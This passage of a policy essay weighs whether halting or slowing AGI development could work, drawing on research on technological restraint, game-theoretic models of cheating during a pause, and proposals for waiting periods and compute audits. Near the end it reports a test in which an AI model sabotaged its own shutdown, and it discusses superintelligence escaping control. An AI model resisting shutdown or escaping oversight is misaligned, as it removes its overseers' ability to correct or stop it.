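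Lamberth and Scharre compare banning all military AI to nineteenth-century states agreeing on "no industrialization." They doubt any regime could stop AI from spreading, because it has so many uses and so many countries would have to agree. But they think governments could ban some military uses if the rules were clear and countries could verify compliance, possibly by restricting computing hardware. Such a ban would be narrower than one on AGI development, which companies would still be free to continue.

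### Research on technological restraint

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has collected dozens of cases in which people delayed or gave up a technology that looked useful or even inevitable. The United States dropped plans for nuclear-powered aircraft and many exotic missile systems. The Soviet Union canceled an early computer network that might have become its own internet. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. His cases also include a ten-year effort to build thinking machines, which the American defense research agency DARPA ended in the early 1990s, moving the money to more practical computing.

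The reasons varied. Some governments feared the risks or wanted to keep to a treaty, while others ran out of money or lost interest because of bureaucratic infighting. In England, inventors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries, partly because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. This gives some support to Scher's expectation that many investors would abandon research if it became illegal.

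Maas concludes that people are somewhat too pessimistic about restraint. Dangerous weapons that were built are better known than those that never were, so historians probably undercount how often restraint has worked. They may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, even though the people who abandoned it thought it could. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made a related argument in 2022, pointing to valuable technologies that societies have slowed or avoided, such as human cloning and some uses of nuclear power.

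But Maas treats restraint on AI as a backup strategy worth studying, and doesn't claim that it would be easy or even wise. Governments and companies found it easier to give up a technology when it took a long time to build and earned nothing along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. AI has these features only weakly or not at all. Maas suggests that law could influence restraint by steering investment in hardware as well as through treaties.

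A serious objection to this research is that scholars choose the cases after they know the outcomes. Someone who looks for abandoned technologies will find many, but the number found doesn't show how often restraint succeeds. Some cases are also doubtful examples of restraint. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive and dangerous to their crews, and a 10-gigaton bomb had no obvious target. Maas's list also includes a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but later historians have found that Japanese villagers kept many guns throughout that period. The bias that Maas describes has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

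A fairer test would start with every technology that seemed attractive at the time and count how many were never built. The closest thing to such a list is Maas's count of roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries undertook or considered. Only ten countries built a bomb, so about 70% of the programs stopped before producing one. That is a high share for such a powerful weapon, although several of the countries that stopped had American protection and many struggled to obtain fissile material. No comparable count exists for technologies that private companies were already selling at a large profit, and hardly any of Maas's examples are of that kind.

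## What incomplete control can achieve

Smugglers have moved AI chips past export controls, some experiments need too little hardware for inspectors to find, and a major government could probably hide a project for a while. Any regime to control AGI development would therefore miss some builders, and according to premise 5, it would fail as a result. The premise is true if a single missed builder can cause a catastrophe that nobody else can prevent, but it is much weaker in other cases.

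### When one builder is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this could ban nuclear physics, but it couldn't explain the ban without revealing the secret. Graduate students who had lost their field would wonder why, and some would work it out. The government also couldn't collect all the glass and metal. Eventually the method would reach people who wanted to use it.

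Bostrom thinks we were lucky that real nuclear weapons need fissile material, and he suspects we may not be lucky every time. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something illegal, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

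General protection against inventions like the bomb made of glass and metal would require real-time surveillance of everyone, everywhere. If AGI is like that bomb, a regime for AGI would need the same surveillance to meet the standard in premise 5. Byrnes's prediction that one gaming card could train a human-level AI comes close to this case. Today's frontier models don't come close, because training one takes tens of thousands of chips.

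AGI could be worse than the easy bomb in one way, because a group that meant no harm might lose control of its system. But defenders can also use AI, whereas there may be no technology that protects a city from a nuclear explosion.

Even if one builder can cause a catastrophe, the number of builders a regime misses can still matter. Suppose each builder has an independent 1% chance of causing one each year. Over ten years, the probability of a catastrophe would be 26% with three missed builders and almost 100% with 100, so a regime that reduced the number from 100 to three would achieve a lot. If each builder's chance were 50% a year, a single missed builder would be 99.9% likely to cause a catastrophe within ten years, and stopping the other 99 would hardly matter. People who favor a complete halt usually believe that anyone who built superintelligence with present methods would probably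 lose control of it, so they have good reason to hold premise 5 in its strict form.

The risk from a group that evades the rules also depends on whether the leading companies keep working. A group with a thousandth of the leader's compute might need about three to seven years to reach the leader's present level. If the leading companies keep working, by then they will have much stronger systems, which they could use to find the group or repair whatever it might attack. Under a complete halt, the leaders make no progress, so a group that evades the rules for long enough will pass them. Premise 5 is therefore a stronger objection to a halt than to a slowdown.

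Bostrom also describes cheaper, partial protection. For example, only a few closely monitored companies could be allowed to buy DNA synthesis machines, and they would make DNA to order for everyone else. Developers could apply the same idea to dangerous AI models by keeping the parameters in a few secure data centers and letting customers use the models remotely.

### A model of two rivals

When two governments agree to pause AGI development, each can respond if it catches the other cheating in time. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how much time they would have and how that changes during a pause.

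The model has a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and by learning from the leader, which closes a share δ of the gap G each month. Its total speed is therefore a + δG. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down. With a constant a, it catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

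months. In Gan's main example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader and takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

Now suppose both countries pause capability research but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same, but compute keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research gets twice as fast every year. A follower that began to cheat at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it began after a year of honest pausing, it would need only 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time.

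Each country then decides whether to cheat. The outcome is worth 2.5 to each country if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps pausing, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both get 1.0. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so it is no better than pausing together once p reaches 32%.

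If inspectors would find a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, they find it within w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w, so a shorter response time requires more monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The required monitoring becomes too expensive when the response time falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Gan varies the assumptions:

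| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also pays off faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
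| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause more valuable compared with cheating. The example ends at 31.8 months because after that a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the 36-month pause ended.

These dates depend heavily on what governments think each outcome is worth, and Gan says no evidence guides two of the main values, so readers shouldn't treat the dates as forecasts. Racing remains a stable outcome throughout, so the model shows only that cooperation is possible. The model also counts the leader as having lost once the follower passes it, even though in the example a leader that waited the full 36 months would still finish first.

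Two other assumptions probably overstate how fast a cheater would progress under an agreement that controls chips. The first is that the cheater can run its normal research program in secret. If inspectors counted chips, it would have only the hardware it had hidden. The second is that compute keeps growing at the same rate, but the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the authority cap chip production. Plan A lets production grow and includes a five-year pause, so secret progress is a more serious problem for it.

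But deterring a government is a low standard. A country that cheats despite a 32% chance of detection still succeeds 68% of the time. That may be acceptable between two governments that calculate as the model assumes, but not if one successful breakout could end civilization.

In the model, the effect of a pause also depends heavily on whether the first country to finish can protect the world from the other's program. If it can, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the other program still runs to completion, the pause lowers it only from 99% to 79%. These probabilities rest on illustrative inputs, including the AI Futures Project's judgment that full-speed development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. But premise 5 also depends on whether those who finish first can stop those who come later, which is uncertain.

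### What accumulates during a pause

Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Others want a shorter but still long delay. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

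Chips and ideas could accumulate during such a pause, and developers could use them all at once when it ended. In Gan's example, the last stretch of development, from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that beats top experts in every field, takes 18 months without a pause but 3.6 months after a 36-month pause. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers delaying the use of new models to delaying their training, partly because delayed training leaves an "algorithmic overhang" of methods that nobody has yet applied.

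*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), an online essay, also opposes a pause, but for nearly the opposite reason. It attributes progress in AI to better chips and growing investment, and argues that a pause would scare off investors and make restarting difficult. If the available compute doubled every six months, it would grow about 1,000-fold over a five-year pause. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, at the recent rate of 49% a year, the same budget would buy about seven times as much compute after five years. So critics who fear a sudden jump when a pause ends and critics who fear that AI would never recover can't both be entirely right. Investment might well continue if companies could still sell their existing models, so a jump is more likely under rules like Plan A's than under a cap on chip production.

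A jump is less dangerous if people have learned enough about safety in the meantime. In Gan's model, a 36-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 2.3%, even though progress afterwards is five times as fast. But the model assumes that safety research goes well without stronger models to study. It also assigns each step in capability a risk that doesn't increase when developers take the step faster. If society needs time to react at each step, the result is too optimistic. An agreement could reduce the jump by letting developers return to full-scale training gradually, but the inspections would have to continue after the pause.

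### Slowing the leading companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He still wants to slow its development. He proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous models. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve future ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day wait.

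Such proposals have support within the industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, though it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

The waiting period would probably cause only a short delay. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they aren't independent. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.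 They are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier argued could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Amodei's proposal would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, and Lifland thinks even the 14-day version is useful practice. Limiting how much compute companies spend on research could produce a larger slowdown. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work, publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and have an outside auditor check it. In the paper's example, research that makes AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and much of the difference goes to serving customers. By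 Cotra's formula, this would slow the discovery of new methods to 55% of its previous pace if people did all the research. If copies of AI systems did it, the pace would fall to 30%, because there would be less compute to run them on.

Dean and Larsen admit that companies could cheat by mislabeling research or using someone else's chips, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The plan's main advantage over a research ban is that auditors have to check only a few companies, whose locations everyone knows. Useful ideas from thousands of other people matter little as long as those people can't catch up with the companies.

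However, competitors abroad might catch up. Gan simulates a rule, similar to Amodei's waiting period, that makes the leader do its research with a model from some months earlier. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 68%. But if the follower keeps racing, the total risk rises from 80% to 87%, because the rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Fixing the share of compute that the leader spends on research works better, since it spreads the delay more evenly. In the best case, with 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the total risk falls to 41%. This favors Dean and Larsen's approach over waiting periods, though it rests on one illustrative model.

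A country with a large enough lead might still slow down alone for a while. The online essay *America First* argues that no other country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore do so. In Gan's account, the leader can stop for up to a year before the follower passes it. Milder rules use up less of a lead, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that it may not even be negative. That may be right for testing and disclosure, but it can't be right for a slowdown lasting many years, which is why Lifland wants a deal with China.

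### Rules that only one side obeys

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, that a deal with China would be worse than useless. They say China wants an agreement because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up. They consider verification nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They would instead deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and skilled people for as long as possible, and have the United States develop AI as fast as it can.

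China's government can make its AI companies follow rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the government has spent four years building the world's most extensive AI regulations, which include mandatory registration and testing of models. That doesn't show that it would obey a treaty or restrain its own secret projects, so outsiders would have to check. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes resident inspectors, like the auditors in the draft agreement. They would look for unapproved training runs, which are easier to recognize than phishing emails.

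Countries that distrust each other have also developed inspection methods together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The experiment helped the two governments make progress on arms control.

An agreement doesn't have to rely on either side's honesty. Both countries in Gan's model would like to cheat, but each complies because the other could find out and restart. Detection doesn't always lead to a response, though. In Dodge and Hochberg's own example, the Treaty of Versailles, other countries knew that Germany was violating the treaty but lacked the will to respond. The same can happen in the model. When Gan uses the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a leader that catches the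 follower cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation can be supported only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race survivable and before monitoring becomes too expensive. I think this is the most serious version of the objection, because it applies even if inspections work perfectly.

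The alternative Dodge and Hochberg prefer also depends on controlling China's access to key inputs without its consent, and they concede that current controls leak. They cite estimates that Western control of those inputs could last five to ten years. Winning a race also wouldn't help if the winner couldn't control its own AI. They themselves report a test in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

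### Preparing for what gets through

If dangerous capabilities will spread anyway, governments can at least use the time before they do. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner called this period, during which defenders can prepare, an "adaptation buffer". It starts when a leading developer first reaches a capability and ends when many others can reach it too.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is an example. In April 2026 the company disclosed that the model had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and it gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg object that this only delayed the spread of the offensive capability. But a delay is enough for adaptation if defenders fix the flaws in time. They may have only four to seven months, judging by how far open-weight models lag behind in hacking ability.

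Defenders don't always use the time well. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it, which may create new weaknesses while people are still repairing old ones. Policy can give defenders somewhat more time by slowing the followers. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader extends the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and halving the growth of its research capacity extends it to 13.3.

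Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want to make resilience central to managing AI risks. They favor many kinds of defense, of which restrictions on development would be at most one. Two of the three researchers had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet and that people should not treat it as a separate species. They now call advanced AI transformative, but still expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit how fast it transforms society. If they are right, institutions have more time to adapt than the pace of AI research suggests.

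But a hacker can use a capable model the day they get it, without waiting for hospitals and banks to reorganize, and slow-moving institutions are easier targets. Resilience still helps against such attacks. Its great advantage is that it works whoever the attacker is and however they got the model, so it doesn't require tracking researchers or counting chips.

It would help much less against a superintelligence that escaped its developer's control, because the danger would begin with the first such system, leaving no buffer. Kapoor and colleagues don't dismiss the possibility that AI will rapidly improve itself, and their new research organization plans to collect evidence on it. If that evidence pointed to very fast progress, resilience would depend on someone slowing development, because defenders can't prepare for abilities that arrive faster than they can make repairs.
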